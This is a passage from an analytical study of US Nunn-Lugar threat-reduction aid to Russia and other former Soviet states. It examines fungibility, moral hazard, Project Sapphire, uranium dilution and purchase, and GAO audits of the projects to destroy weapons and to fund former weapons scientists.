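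The answer is weaker for Russia's missiles. Russia had eliminated many of the launchers covered by the START treaty before much American aid arrived, and the Clinton administration did not dispute that Russia could probably afford to comply on its own. It argued that the aid made the work faster and safer. But if Russia would have paid for the same work a few years later, the aid still freed that money for other uses, and the donor bought only the earlier completion and the extra safety.

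Kelly's charge is hard to reconcile with another of his complaints, that the programme had so far done very little. Aid cannot free more money than it is worth, and the roughly $120 million that the United States spent in the first three years would not have covered much of the cost of a war. The charge became stronger once spending had risen.

A low S is less reassuring when the aid pays scientists. If a weapons institute would have lost a physicist because it couldn't pay him, a grant that keeps him there frees no money, but it preserves a capability that the recipient was about to lose. *Beyond Nunn-Lugar* (Sokolski and Riisager, 2002) reports that official reviews had raised this concern, because the United States had monitored some of its help to weapons institutes so poorly that it might have helped to maintain Russia's weapons capabilities. The State Department replied that it could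 be sure the grants did not support weapons work. Since it saw the grants mainly as a way to stop scientists from selling their skills abroad, it could accept a better-staffed Russian institute if that meant fewer scientists working for Iran. Whether a donor should accept this depends on whether it fears the Russian or the Iranian program more.

To test for fungibility, an auditor would compare the recipient's own spending on a task before and after the aid began, then do the same for similar tasks that received no aid. If Russia cut its own spending on the aided tasks but not on the others, S was large. Congress tried a simpler check, asking the administration to report whenever Russia wanted the United States to pay a greater share of a project's costs. Such a request suggests that the recipient is withdrawing its own money, although it could also mean that the recipient has run out of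 money.

### Keeping a danger in order to be paid

Moral hazard is the incentive to create or keep a danger because others pay to reduce it. The most suggestive case is that of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which agreed in the Lisbon Protocol of 1992 to return their nuclear weapons to Russia. Each then began to question the commitment and complained about the cost of eliminating missiles and bases. The Clinton administration promised to help with the costs if they kept to the agreement. All three then approved the START treaty, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, and sent the warheads back.

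The administration cited this as a success. When auditors found that little equipment had yet arrived, it replied that the promise of aid had changed decisions. But if a promise of money can persuade a hesitating state to disarm, other states can learn to hesitate in order to get paid. Woolf's account is consistent with either a government that could not afford the work or one that had realized that hesitating could bring it aid.

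Neither reading implies that anyone would build weapons to be paid for scrapping them. By May 2003 the United States had committed about $635 million to Ukraine and $159 million to Kazakhstan, mostly as services from contractors, and a nuclear arsenal costs far more than that to create. But a state that has inherited an arsenal has already avoided that expense. It gains from delay whenever the extra aid it can extract outweighs the expense of guarding the weapons for another year and the annoyance to its neighbours. Haggling over an existing danger is therefore much more plausible than creating a new one for the payment.

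The incentive also depends on how the donor pays. Payment for destroying a missile ends when the missile is gone. A programme that pays weapons scientists every year, with no cut-off date for joining, rewards an institute for employing them and makes it more attractive to new graduates. Sokolski and Riisager cite a poll in which more than a third of Russian university students would consider working in the closed nuclear cities, which they attribute to the lack of private jobs rather than to foreign grants. Still, limiting grants to people who did weapons work before a fixed date would remove most of the reason to train more weapons scientists.

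A recipient that pays little of a project's cost may be careless about what it requests. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant in Russia to dispose of liquid rocket fuel. During construction Russia used the fuel for space launches, so the plant stood idle. Using the fuel removed the danger, but Russia would presumably have thought harder about building the plant with its own money. Representative Duncan Hunter's remedy was to require American managers on site. Cost-sharing is a more direct remedy because it gives the recipient a reason to cancel a project it no longer needs.

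The moral hazard objection would gain support if delays in disarmament grew longer when a donor was considering more money, or if the number of declared weapons scientists rose after grants became available. Researchers would need to check any such rise against old staff lists, since a new grant also gives real former weapons scientists a reason to come forward.

### Safer weapons that are easier to deploy

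Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent people from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A rival that trusts the locks can hand weapons to distant commanders, or keep more of them ready to fire, with less fear that somebody will use one without orders. Suppose a lock halves each deployed weapon's yearly chance of unauthorised use, and the rival responds by deploying three times as many weapons. The total risk then rises by half, and the rival also has a more usable arsenal.

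Explaining a lock may also reveal something about the warhead. A donor can avoid part of this problem by choosing techniques that do little for readiness, such as a fence around a uranium store, which protects the uranium without making a missile easier to launch. A lock, by contrast, works inside a weapon that the recipient means to keep. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) apply the same caution to AI.

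*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines why states share nuclear safety and security techniques with rivals in some cases and withhold them in others. Ding notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in this area even during the Cold War. An accidental explosion anywhere would endanger other countries, which gives the most experienced state a reason to offer its methods to everyone. But the United States was inconsistent about sharing the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union learn about the idea, partly by describing it in public. In the 1990s, Washington decided against giving China similar help. After 2001, it helped Pakistan with other kinds of nuclear security but withheld the locks.

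Ding's explanation is largely technical. A donor can convey the principle of a simple lock in a speech and leave the engineering to the recipient. More complex locks are harder to separate from the design of the weapon, and teaching people to build them involves tacit knowledge. Specialists on both sides must therefore know each other well enough to pass on the method without revealing the weapon's design. Rivalry alone does not rule out help, but a donor that has cut its scientists' contacts may no longer be able to help with more complex locks.

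The explanation is plausible, but these cases aren't enough to confirm or reject it. They are few, the United States is the donor in all of them, and politics changed along with the technology. Washington had reasons to distrust Beijing in the 1990s that were unrelated to the complexity of the locks. Ding also studies the decision to share, so the cases don't show whether sharing prevented an accident or led anyone to deploy more weapons. Finding out would require comparing how many warheads a recipient kept outside central storage, and how ready they were to fire, before and after it received the technique.

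Later help may depend on existing contacts between specialists. NTI (2026), an organisation that works on nuclear security, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement between the United States and China on the subject. In July 2026 it held an unofficial meeting of experts from the two countries near Beijing, in a centre that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier. Such meetings may help specialists stay in touch, but they probably cannot transfer much tacit knowledge unless the laboratories take part officially.

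### A scientist's choice

Grants to individuals rest on a theory about what makes people leave. In its simplest form, a scientist compares two monthly sums and stays if:

w + g + t > (1 − q) × f − m

Here w is his pay at home, g is the grant, and t is his attachment to home, measured as the sum he would want for giving up his family, friends and language. The foreign offer is f, the chance that someone stops him before he can take it up is q, and the cost of moving, spread over the length of the contract, is m. The model assumes that he earns nothing if he is stopped, but a prison sentence would make leaving even less attractive.

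The table uses the Russian salary of $100 a month and the Iranian offer of $5,000 reported in the 1990s. The other figures are invented, including a 40 per cent chance of being stopped, a moving cost of $200 a month and a grant of $300.

| Scientist | Foreign offer | Attachment | Value of leaving | Value of staying, no grant | Value of staying, with grant | Effect of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
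| Modest offer, weak ties | $1,500 | $400 | $700 | $500 | $800 | He stays instead of leaving |
| Large offer, weak ties | $5,000 | $400 | $2,800 | $500 | $800 | None: he leaves anyway |
| Large offer, strong ties | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,800 | $3,100 | $3,400 | None: he stays anyway |

A grant changes a scientist's decision only if he would otherwise leave and it exceeds the gap between the foreign offer and what staying is worth to him. For the scientist with a modest offer, that gap is $200, so a $300 grant is enough. The scientist with a large offer and weak ties would need a grant of more than $2,300 a month, or 23 times his salary. The one with strong ties would stay without a grant.

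Most of the Russian scientists who received Iranian offers reportedly refused them, which suggests that strong ties were common. Grants can still be useful, because a foreign weapons programme may need only a handful of people. But a donor cannot tell how strong each scientist's ties are, so it has to pay many scientists to reach the few whose decision it can change. If 1,000 people receive $300 a month and 20 of them would otherwise have left, each changed decision costs $180,000 a year. That could be good value if the 20 include experienced weapons designers, but not if they are junior staff whom the foreign programme could easily replace.

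Higher salaries and policing can also close this gap. Lee (2006), in *Reappraising Nuclear Security Strategy*, reports that pay at Snezhinsk, one of Russia's main weapons laboratories, had reached $262 a month by early 2003. With that salary and no grant, the scientist in the first row falls only $38 short. Policing can have a larger effect when the offer is large. If the chance of being stopped rises from 40 to 90 per cent, the $5,000 offer is worth only $300 after moving costs, and even the scientist with weak ties stays without a grant. Lee reports that by the 2000s the Federal Security Service, Russia's domestic security agency, was present throughout the nuclear sector and controlled who could enter the closed cities. A fall in departures during those years could therefore be due to the economy, the police or the grants.

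Lee also objects that financial need is only one motive, alongside greed, resentment and ideological conviction. He cites the spy Klaus Fuchs, who was neither unemployed nor desperate. In the model, a resentful scientist has little attachment to home, perhaps even a negative one, and an ideologically committed scientist would work for the other side without pay. A greedy scientist is hard to satisfy with a few hundred dollars.

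The model also assumes that a scientist either stays or sells, so it leaves out one who stays home and sells designs by e-mail. Suppose he can sell a document for $10,000, with a 5 per cent chance that the donor finds out and cancels three years of grants worth $10,800. His expected loss is only $540, so the threat of losing the grant barely affects his decision. The grant deters this kind of sale only if someone is likely to notice it. Testing the theory therefore requires comparing funded scientists with similar unfunded ones, rather than just counting those who stayed. It also requires asking about contacts with foreign buyers as well as plans to move.

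### Transfers that the state approves

All of this assumes that the scientist acts against his government's wishes. A grant to a scientist does not stop a sale that his government has approved. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia as Rogue Proliferator* (2000) claimed that Russia was spreading weapons of mass destruction as a matter of policy. It counted sales of rocket stages, long-range missiles disguised as space launchers and the technology for putting several warheads on one missile, even if no warheads were sold. Some of these items have civilian uses, so the sales alone do not prove that Russia intended to spread nuclear weapons.

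Sokolski and Riisager note that President Putin made a $300 million arms deal with Iran while supporters of the Nunn-Lugar programmes were seeking an extra $316 million for them. Lee describes "a brain drain of sorts" in which Russia sent thousands of specialists to Iran on temporary assignments to build the nuclear power station at Bushehr. A specialist on such an assignment runs no risk of being stopped from leaving, keeps his job at home and returns to his family when it ends. This removes nearly every reason not to go, so a grant would have to compete with the foreign pay almost by itself.

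Grants and fences are still useful when a government exports dangerous technology itself, because a thief who sells uranium against the government's wishes is dangerous whatever else it exports. They are worth less where the same buyer could be supplied through either official or private sales. If Iran had a 70 per cent chance of getting a particular skill through official contracts anyway, preventing a private sale would achieve only 30 per cent of what it would have done otherwise. This reduction does not apply to a buyer to whom Russia would never sell, such as a terrorist group. Lee therefore recommends diplomacy, deterrence and sanctions against deliberate transfers by states, but keeps the security of nuclear material at its source as the most immediate priority.

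Sorting known transfers by who authorised them would show how much the objection matters. If most went through licensed contracts, programmes for individuals were aimed at the smaller part of the problem. Some cases would be hard to classify. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya for years before his network collapsed in early 2004. Lee classes him as a senior official who wilfully circumvented state policy, but as the father of Pakistan's bomb he was hardly the kind of underpaid researcher donors had designed their grants for.

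## Records and audits of weapons and nuclear material

Nobody could measure how much American help reduced the chance of a stolen bomb, so officials counted what they had paid for, such as scrapped missiles and fenced buildings. Auditors can inspect these outputs. The records contain much less about outcomes, such as fewer thefts, but they are detailed enough to distinguish work that removed a danger from work that produced an empty building.

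### The scorecard

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which managed the CTR programme day to day, kept a running tally that Senator Lugar often cited. The final edition, DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), lists the totals with a baseline from about 1994 and a target for 2018. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which reprinted the scorecard, dates the totals to 31 May 2013. The last column below compares the totals with the original stock.

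| Item | Stock around 1994 | Total by May 2013 | Target for 2018 | Total as share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 | 57% |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 | 63% |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 | 60% |
| Mobile missile launchers destroyed | 442 | 197 | 359 | 45% |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 | 67% |
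| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 936 | 695 | 748 | 74% |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 | 69% |
| Chemical agent destroyed (metric tons) | 39,986 | 4,128 | 5,477 | 10% |

DTRA's percentages are higher because it measured progress against the targets. It reported 75 per cent for chemical agent, although the programme had destroyed only a tenth of the stock. Measuring against targets is a reasonable way to manage projects, since the United States never undertook to destroy the whole stock, but a hurried reader could mistake the percentage for the share of the danger that had been removed.

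DTRA seems to have calculated the warhead figure from the number of missiles destroyed, rather than by counting warheads. In another summary, it wrote that destroying 2,531 missiles had deactivated "up to" 7,616 associated warheads. A deactivated warhead is no longer on its missile, but Russia may have dismantled it, stored it or kept it for another missile. The tally does not show which.

Most of this work was done by mid-2007, when The Foreign Service Journal (2007) listed more than 6,900 deactivated warheads and 30 destroyed submarines, about nine tenths of the totals six years later.

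The totals include all the nuclear missiles and warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. When the Soviet Union dissolved, these countries had on their soil what would have been the world's third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals, but by the end of 1996 they had no nuclear weapons left.

### What would have happened anyway

The START treaty required Russia to do much of this destruction, so the aid mainly made the work faster and safer, as the Clinton administration argued. Russia took over the remaining work itself in 2013, when its Defence Ministry stopped cooperating, but that is weak evidence of what it would have done without aid in the early 1990s, when it was short of money. A poor government has a reason to retire old missiles, because they are expensive to keep on alert, but it may then leave them in their silos because draining the fuel and cutting them up also costs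 money.

The aid probably made more difference to tasks that START did not require, such as improving security at Russia's warhead stores. The United States paid for upgrades at 24 of these stores and for 616 train shipments of warheads, which DTRA says went to safer storage or to destruction.

Kazakhstan had its own reasons to disarm. It lacked the facilities and technical staff to maintain nuclear weapons. It also needed Western technology to develop its oil, and could expect Western support only if it gave up those weapons. American money for dismantling missiles was one of several inducements, and probably not the largest.

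### Project Sapphire

Kazakhstan also had a stock of uranium that no arms treaty covered. A Soviet project to fuel Alfa-class submarines had left about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly 90 per cent uranium-235, in a warehouse at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant outside Ust-Kamenogorsk. The material was enough for about 24 bombs, but the plant had poor records of it and guarded it badly. American officials learned of it in the early 1990s.

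Senior Russian officials described the uranium as waste and said that Kazakhstan or the United States could have it, though Russia might have claimed it as Soviet property. The Americans and Kazakhs kept their plans secret so that no other government would hear about the warehouse and try to steal from it.

President Clinton approved the operation in a classified directive on 7 October 1994. A team of 31 people worked twelve-hour days at the plant from 14 October to 11 November. They found 1,032 containers holding seven kinds of uranium, some of it mixed with toxic beryllium, and repacked the material into 448 shipping containers. Trucks took the shipment to the airport, and three C-5 transport aircraft flew it to Delaware in about 20 hours. The administration announced the operation on 23 November.

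Kazakhstan received compensation worth about $30 million, according to Vladimir Shkolnik, who headed its nuclear agency. Part of it came as medical equipment, computers and vehicles. The total works out at about $50,000 a kilogram, or $1.25 million for each bomb the material could have produced.

This removal comes about as close as anything in the record to a proven reduction in danger. Nobody knows whether a thief or a foreign buyer would have reached the warehouse, but after November 1994 there was nothing in it to steal. The donor did not need to inspect the site for years afterwards or make sure that its fence was repaired. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The owner was willing and had no use for the uranium, which fitted into three aircraft. Russia had about a thousand times as much weapons-usable material and regarded much of it as an asset.

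### Buying the uranium

On 18 February 1993, Russia agreed to dilute 500 metric tons of its highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons and sell the diluted uranium to the United States as fuel for civilian reactors.

Dilution mixes the weapons uranium with material that contains less uranium-235. If the weapons uranium contains h per cent uranium-235, the added material b per cent and the fuel t per cent, each kilogram of weapons uranium needs (h − t) / (t − b) kilograms of added material. With round figures of h = 90, b = 1 and t = 4, that is 86 / 3, or nearly 29 kilograms, so one kilogram from a warhead makes almost 30 kilograms of fuel. Anyone who wanted to make a bomb from the fuel would have to enrich it again, which takes a large industrial plant.

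By mid-2007, Russia had diluted 285 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, according to The Foreign Service Journal. That is enough for about 11,400 bombs at 25 kilograms each, the amount implied by the estimate for Ulba.

The arrangement avoids some of the problems with aid. Russia earned money by delivering, so it had a reason to finish the job, and the buyer could weigh and test what arrived. Unlike most Nunn-Lugar aid, the payment was in cash, but the United States got fuel in return, so the subsidy was at most whatever it paid above the market price. The method only works for materials with a civilian use, so it would not work for nerve gas.

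The sale also left the store that the Defense Department was building at Mayak largely without a purpose. The store cost about $335 million and had room for 25,344 containers, two thirds of them meant for HEU. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Construction Projects* (2003) reports that the department had never obtained a commitment to store any particular amount there. In 2003, Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy said that it was diluting its surplus HEU for sale and would store only 25 metric tons of plutonium, which would fill a quarter of the space. One part of the American government had in effect built storage for uranium that another part was buying. Diluted uranium is safer than stored HEU, so the unused space wasted money but did not add to the danger.

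### Guarding what Russia kept

Most of the material stayed where it was, and the US Energy Department tried to make it harder to steal. The three parts of its material protection, control and accounting programme guard against different kinds of thief.

Physical protection is the fences, sensors, strong doors and guards that keep outsiders away or delay them until more guards arrive. Material control applies to people who are allowed inside. It includes rules about who may open a vault and whether a second person must be present, and detectors at the exits that can pick up uranium in somebody's pocket. Accounting is the record of how much material each building should contain. Staff check the record by weighing and measuring the material.

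Suppose a plant starts the year with 800 kilograms of uranium, receives 400 and ships 350. It should have 850 left. If the staff find only 843, the missing 7 kilograms might have been stolen, or they might be stuck to the inside of the pipes. If the staff can measure the stock only to within 1 per cent, or 8.5 kilograms, they cannot tell from the books whether 7 kilograms were stolen or the measurement was wrong. An employee who takes a little at a time could stay below that limit for years, so a plant needs the exit detectors as well as the books.

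The department worked in two stages. Rapid upgrades were fairly simple, such as stronger doors and bricked-up windows. Comprehensive upgrades added things like electronic sensors, cameras and computerised accounting. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), the department reported buildings to Congress as "secure" once they had the rapid upgrades, even where it still planned comprehensive ones. Yet most of its measures against theft by insiders, such as the employees arrested near Chelyabinsk in 1998, came with the comprehensive upgrades, although it regarded insiders as one of its most pressing worries.

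GAO called the figures potentially misleading and recommended counting differently. On 21 May 2007, the department's nuclear security agency replied that it had changed its measures to show how much security each stage provided. That summer, The Foreign Service Journal still reported that 83 per cent of Russian facilities storing such material had "received security upgrades", which could mean anything from a new lock to a complete security system.

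The revised count was still a count of equipment. A better test would be to send in a team posing as thieves, or as a dishonest shift of workers, and record how often they got material out. Russia would have had good reason to keep the results secret, since they would have shown real thieves how to steal material.

Congress provided about $6.4 billion for this work between 1993 and 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service. Russia was supposed to pay for all the upkeep from 2013. In 2007, however, Energy Department officials acknowledged to GAO that their database did not accurately show whether Russia was preparing to do so. They had been tracking signs of preparation at 15 sites and promised to extend this to the others as each was finished. After Russia ended the cooperation in late 2014, outsiders had more difficulty judging the condition of the sites.

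### The fuel that went into space

Many Soviet missiles burned heptyl, a toxic liquid fuel, with an oxidiser called amyl. In the early 1990s, Russian officials said their heptyl tanks were full and the commercial space programme could not use the fuel. If nobody disposed of it, work on destroying the missiles might stall. The United States first offered mobile incinerators, then agreed in 1994 to finance plants that would turn the liquids into commercial chemicals. In April 1995 it hired the American company Thiokol to build a plant at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia to process 30,000 metric tons of heptyl.

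The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002) explains what went wrong. In September 1993, the United States had also agreed to let Russia launch satellites for foreign customers, and Russia's Proton rocket burns heptyl. Russia had stopped making heptyl, so when launches increased in 1996, it began reprocessing the missile fuel. Between 1995 and June 2002, it launched 102 heptyl-fuelled rockets, which used about 12,500 metric tons of heptyl. Engine tests may have used much more. American officials learned of this in an informal conversation in January 2002, when the plant was almost ready to open.

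Russian officials had given some warning in December 1992, when they mentioned using missile fuel for launches, though they expected to need only 3,000 metric tons. American inspectors visited three times between 1996 and 1999. On the last two visits, they compared the serial numbers on the fuel containers with a list but took the Russians' word for the contents, because they had no equipment for examining them safely. The inspectors had no right to measure the fuel in the storage tanks, and the Pentagon's policy office had never asked for one. The inspections stopped after June 1999 because the two governments had not agreed on new procedures.

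The Pentagon's partner in the agreement also did not control the fuel. By 2002 that partner was the Russian space agency, but the fuel belonged to the Defence Ministry, which was selling it for the Proton rocket. The space agency's project manager said he had learned this only in December 2001. He put 75 per cent of the blame for not telling the Americans on the ministry and 25 per cent on his own agency. The agreement did not require either body to deliver fuel and set no penalty for non-delivery.

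By July 2002 the United States had spent $95.5 million on the heptyl plant and on designing a second one for the oxidiser. It was also paying more than $197,000 a month to guard and maintain the idle site while officials decided what to do with it.

Yet Russia had gone on scrapping missiles without the plant. It used American railcars and tank containers to move the fuel, so some of the help was useful, but once the fuel had a buyer, Russia no longer needed anyone to destroy it. The effort Russia would have made anyway (S in the earlier discussion of fungibility) was close to zero in 1993 and much higher by 1996. The American managers checked the 1993 figure and then relied on it for years.

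### Shchuch'ye

The Pentagon paid for a plant at Shchuch'ye, in Russia's Kurgan region, to destroy 5,460 metric tons of nerve agent, about 14 per cent of Russia's chemical stockpile. Most of the munitions were artillery shells, nearly two million of them. Machines would drill into each one and drain it, and the plant would then neutralise the agent.

The Pentagon first expected to spend about $750 million on the plant and start operating it in 2006. By 2003 the estimate was $887 million, with a start in 2008. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2006) gives the next estimate as $1.039 billion, with a handover to Russia in 2009. GAO doubted that even this was realistic.

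The congressional freeze on construction money delayed the start of work from March 2001 to March 2003. Most later delays came from working in Russia. In early 2004, a reorganisation of the Russian government abolished the office that exempted American equipment from value added tax. The exemption still existed, but nobody could approve it for more than six months, and shipments from the United States stopped. The contractor's staff also had to leave Russia every six months to renew their visas. This travel had cost about $3 million by late 2005.

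Finding builders was even harder. Parsons, the American company in charge, could hire only from a short list that the Russian government drew up and a joint commission examined. One of the largest firms on the list went bankrupt in 2005 after an executive embezzled millions of dollars. Parsons received only one adequate bid to finish Building 101, where the machines would open the shells. The bid was $310 million. Parsons had estimated $56 million, which an independent analysis supported, and the Pentagon had budgeted $71 million.

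Parsons cancelled the tender in March 2006 and started again with three more firms on the list. Waiting cost more than $3 million a month, but the bid was $239 million over budget, enough to cover more than six years of waiting at that rate. Holding out was the right decision financially, though it left the nerve agent in its shells for longer.

The Pentagon also had poor information about its own project. It had allocated $6.7 million for a system to compare the work done with the money spent. GAO found that addition errors in the monthly reports from September 2005 to January 2006 had left out almost $29 million of costs. In March 2006, officials could not say when the plant would be finished or what it would cost.

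Judging by the 2013 scorecard, the plant did eventually work. The programme's target for chemical agent was within 17 metric tons of the Shchuch'ye stock, so nearly all of the 4,128 tons destroyed by then must have come from there. Based on the 2005 estimate, the United States was paying about $190,000 per ton. Russia planned to spend $5.6 billion on its entire stockpile, or $140,000 per ton. The comparison is rough because Russia's figure was a forecast and the American figure excludes a second destruction building and the utilities, which Russia paid for.

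Russia had promised under the Chemical Weapons Convention to destroy its whole stock by 2012, so here too the aid may mainly have brought the work forward. It may also have changed which weapons were destroyed first. Russia wanted to begin with large munitions, because destroying them would reduce the tonnage faster and help it meet its deadlines. GAO expected the smaller munitions at Shchuch'ye to become less of a priority. A donor worried about theft would want the smaller ones destroyed first, since a shell is much easier to carry off than a missile warhead.

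### How the Pentagon changed its methods

In January 2003, a year after the news about the rocket fuel, Russian officials reported that the regional government had refused land for another American project, a plant at Votkinsk to destroy solid-fuel rocket motors. The project had moved to Votkinsk after residents of Perm objected, and people in Votkinsk had protested as well. American managers did not list the land as a risk until April 2002, and they had spent $99.7 million by the time they gave up on the plant.

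GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) traces both failures partly to empty desks. From 1998 to 2003, the Pentagon had left vacant several of the posts that were supposed to oversee costs and schedules. Policy staff filled in, although by their own director's account they were not qualified to manage such work. The Pentagon filled the posts in July 2003 and changed its procedures:

- Managers now divided each project into three phases and wrote down the conditions for moving from one to the next.
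- A named senior official decided whether a project had met them.
- A written plan for each project listed what each government had to provide, and either side could stop work if the other defaulted.
- Officials from both governments met twice a year to review their commitments.

The new system's early results were encouraging. In 2003, the Pentagon dropped a missile project in Ukraine at the development stage because Ukraine's preferred destruction method was too risky. The following spring, it halted new construction at Shchuch'ye for about three months, until Russia stopped insisting on unnecessary changes to a boiler house. Of 30 officials GAO interviewed, 24 said the new system had improved the projects, although these officials ran the system themselves.

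It is hard to say more than that, because the Pentagon did not evaluate projects after they ended. GAO had recommended such evaluations in 2001, and the department had agreed to make periodic assessments, but by June 2005 it had not formally reviewed any of the 77 projects it had completed. The problems with the Shchuch'ye accounts also came after the reforms. Dividing projects into phases and getting written commitments protects a donor against surprises from the recipient, but does not prevent accounting errors by the donor's own contractor.

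Some scholars instead argue that cooperation slowed in this period when officials displaced the scientists who had started it, because the scientists trusted each other and could settle technical matters without a negotiation. The rocket-fuel affair gives this some support, since engineers in regular contact with the people launching Protons would probably have heard where the heptyl was going long before 2002. But scientists could not have obtained a land permit in Votkinsk or reopened a tax office in Moscow. The timing also weakens the argument, because officials took over as the work moved from joint physics experiments to guarded military sites, where Russia would have been slower to cooperate with anyone.

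## Records and audits of payments to scientists

The programmes for weapons scientists also reported outputs, mainly the number of people they had paid.

By March 1996, two years after it opened, the ISTC had funded 236 projects and paid part of the salaries of about 12,500 scientists and engineers in five countries, according to the National Research Council. Its donors had contributed about $140 million, including $64 million from the United States and $53.5 million from the European Union. The US Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) cost about $309 million between 1994 and 2007, and the department claimed to have supported more than 16,770 people. Weiner (2011), in *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*, puts total US spending to stop the spread of Soviet weapons expertise at more than $1.2 billion by 2008.

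These head counts are a poor guide to how many transfers the money prevented. Most of the scientists listed would probably have kept their secrets without a grant, and a few may have sold something despite receiving one. The National Research Council warned that "one or two" people like the spy Klaus Fuchs could do damage. The ISTC might have failed even if only two of its 12,500 scientists had sold a warhead design. The two programmes' totals also cannot simply be added together, because both paid scientists at Arzamas-16 and may have counted some of the same people.

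### The 1996 assessment

The Defense Department, which had provided the first $49 million of the American contribution to the ISTC, commissioned the National Research Council's assessment in May 1995. Committee members travelled to Russia that November, and smaller groups returned in May 1996. They visited or met representatives of 13 institutes with ISTC grants and spoke to about 100 scientists. The ISTC's staff helped to arrange the visits, and the National Research Council acknowledges that the American offices running the programme recommended sites. The committee therefore heard mostly from people who were receiving ISTC money, at places the programme's managers had helped to choose.

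The evidence on emigration was thin. Russia had close to a million scientists and engineers in 1991 and between 650,000 and 750,000 by 1994. Russian statisticians counted just over 2,000 emigrants a year from the science sector, so emigration accounted for roughly 2 per cent of the loss. Institute directors said that many of their best people had taken commercial jobs in Russia. None of these figures counted weapons scientists separately, and the Russian statisticians called the origin of the more sensational emigration figures "a mystery", the National Research Council reports.

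The visits suggested that the risk varied widely between institutes. At Arzamas-16 the government controlled people's movements tightly, and the committee thought scientists there were less likely than others to be lured away. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, a biological institute that had done research for the Soviet military had lost half its staff since 1990, including many of its best scientists. The remaining researchers did not know, or would not say, where their former colleagues had gone. Yet the ISTC gave its largest number of grants to Arzamas-16 and the other nuclear weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70. Only 7 per cent of the people it funded had a background in chemical or biological weapons, which the committee considered too few given the threat. The nuclear designers may have had more dangerous knowledge, but the controls at Arzamas-16 were already helping to keep scientists from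 leaving, which was one purpose of the grants.

The committee found that the ISTC had met its main objective, which was to provide weapons scientists with opportunities for other work. The visits were good evidence of this output, since members could see laboratories where people were developing detectors for gas leaks or containers for plutonium. The committee also concluded that the ISTC had reduced the risk of proliferation, because scientists with an income and Western colleagues would be less likely to accept offers from hostile governments. This is plausible, but the committee had no comparison group with which to test it. When the report came out in November 1996, RFE/RL (1996), a broadcaster funded by the US government, said that the effort was "paying off".

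The grants covered about half of a researcher's time on average, and GAO had pointed out in 1995 that scientists might spend the other half on weapons. The committee found no evidence that ISTC money was paying for military work, and it regarded even part-time support as useful because it encouraged openness. But the ISTC paid researchers directly, and institute directors could then give some of those researchers' ordinary salary to colleagues who had no grant. The money was therefore fungible within an institute, and a grant for environmental research could help pay someone who worked on warheads even though the full grant went to the intended researcher.

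The committee also found that many of the Western scientists named as collaborators did little more than make one short visit a year. The ISTC had had "only limited success" in helping scientists join a market economy, because Russian industry had little money to buy inventions and most weapons scientists had never had to find a customer. The National Research Council advised the United States to continue its core funding until at least 2003, the year by which the US government had planned to reduce it to zero.

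The case for paying people quickly was strong at the time. In October 1996 the director of one of Russia's main nuclear design laboratories killed himself. His staff had not been paid for five months, and he left a note describing his shame. Weiner concludes that some institutes would have closed in the early 1990s without American research contracts.

### Who received the Energy Department's money

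GAO audited the IPP programme in 2007, after the Russian economy had been growing for years. The auditors selected 207 of the programme's 929 projects, taking account of cost, location and the laboratory in charge, but could obtain usable payment records for only 97. Some of the others had not yet paid anyone, and the Department of Energy had not collected lists of participants before 2000.

The 97 projects had paid 6,453 people. Of these, 3,472 (54 per cent) had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million in payments, or about 40 per cent. This was an average of about $2,900 each, compared with about $5,000 for those who did claim such experience.

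The department's guidance required at least 60 per cent of the people on each project to have had relevant experience before 1991. Of the 97 projects, 58 fell short. Representatives of five American laboratories thought the target was 50 per cent, and one had never heard of a minimum. Projects also changed their staff after approval. One project to look for useful biological compounds listed 27 people in its proposal and paid 152. Another, to develop straw-fired boilers in Ukraine, paid 24 people, only five of whom were named in the proposal the department reviewed.

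GAO had not chosen its projects at random and warned that the results could not be applied to the whole programme. The department replied that financial records for all its projects showed that a majority of participants had weapons experience. Both claims could be true. The audited projects covered about 38 per cent of the people the department said it had supported, so a majority of all participants would have weapons experience if about 52 per cent of the rest did. GAO doubted that the department had had time to analyse all the records before replying. Either way, the department's total of 16,770 people included thousands who did not claim to have the expertise that the programme was meant to contain.

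About 15 per cent of the people in the sample were born in 1970 or later, so they were 21 or younger when the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO consulted said the American programme's money helped them to recruit and keep younger scientists. They often worried about losing these people to the United States and Western Europe.

The department answered that projects sometimes needed younger staff to succeed scientifically and commercially, and that this success would attract the older weapons scientists. Officials at the Livermore laboratory argued that weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next. That is probably true, but it could be a reason to stop funding weapons institutes to recruit young people. Representative John Dingell said in Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists*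 that the audit raised the question of whether the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists.

### The 2,790 jobs

In the long term, the department wanted to move weapons scientists into private employment. It claimed to have helped create 2,790 such jobs through 50 projects, but GAO reviewed 48 of the projects and could not confirm many of the jobs. Arnaudo's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* overstates this finding by saying that GAO could not verify the jobs in 48 of the 50 projects.

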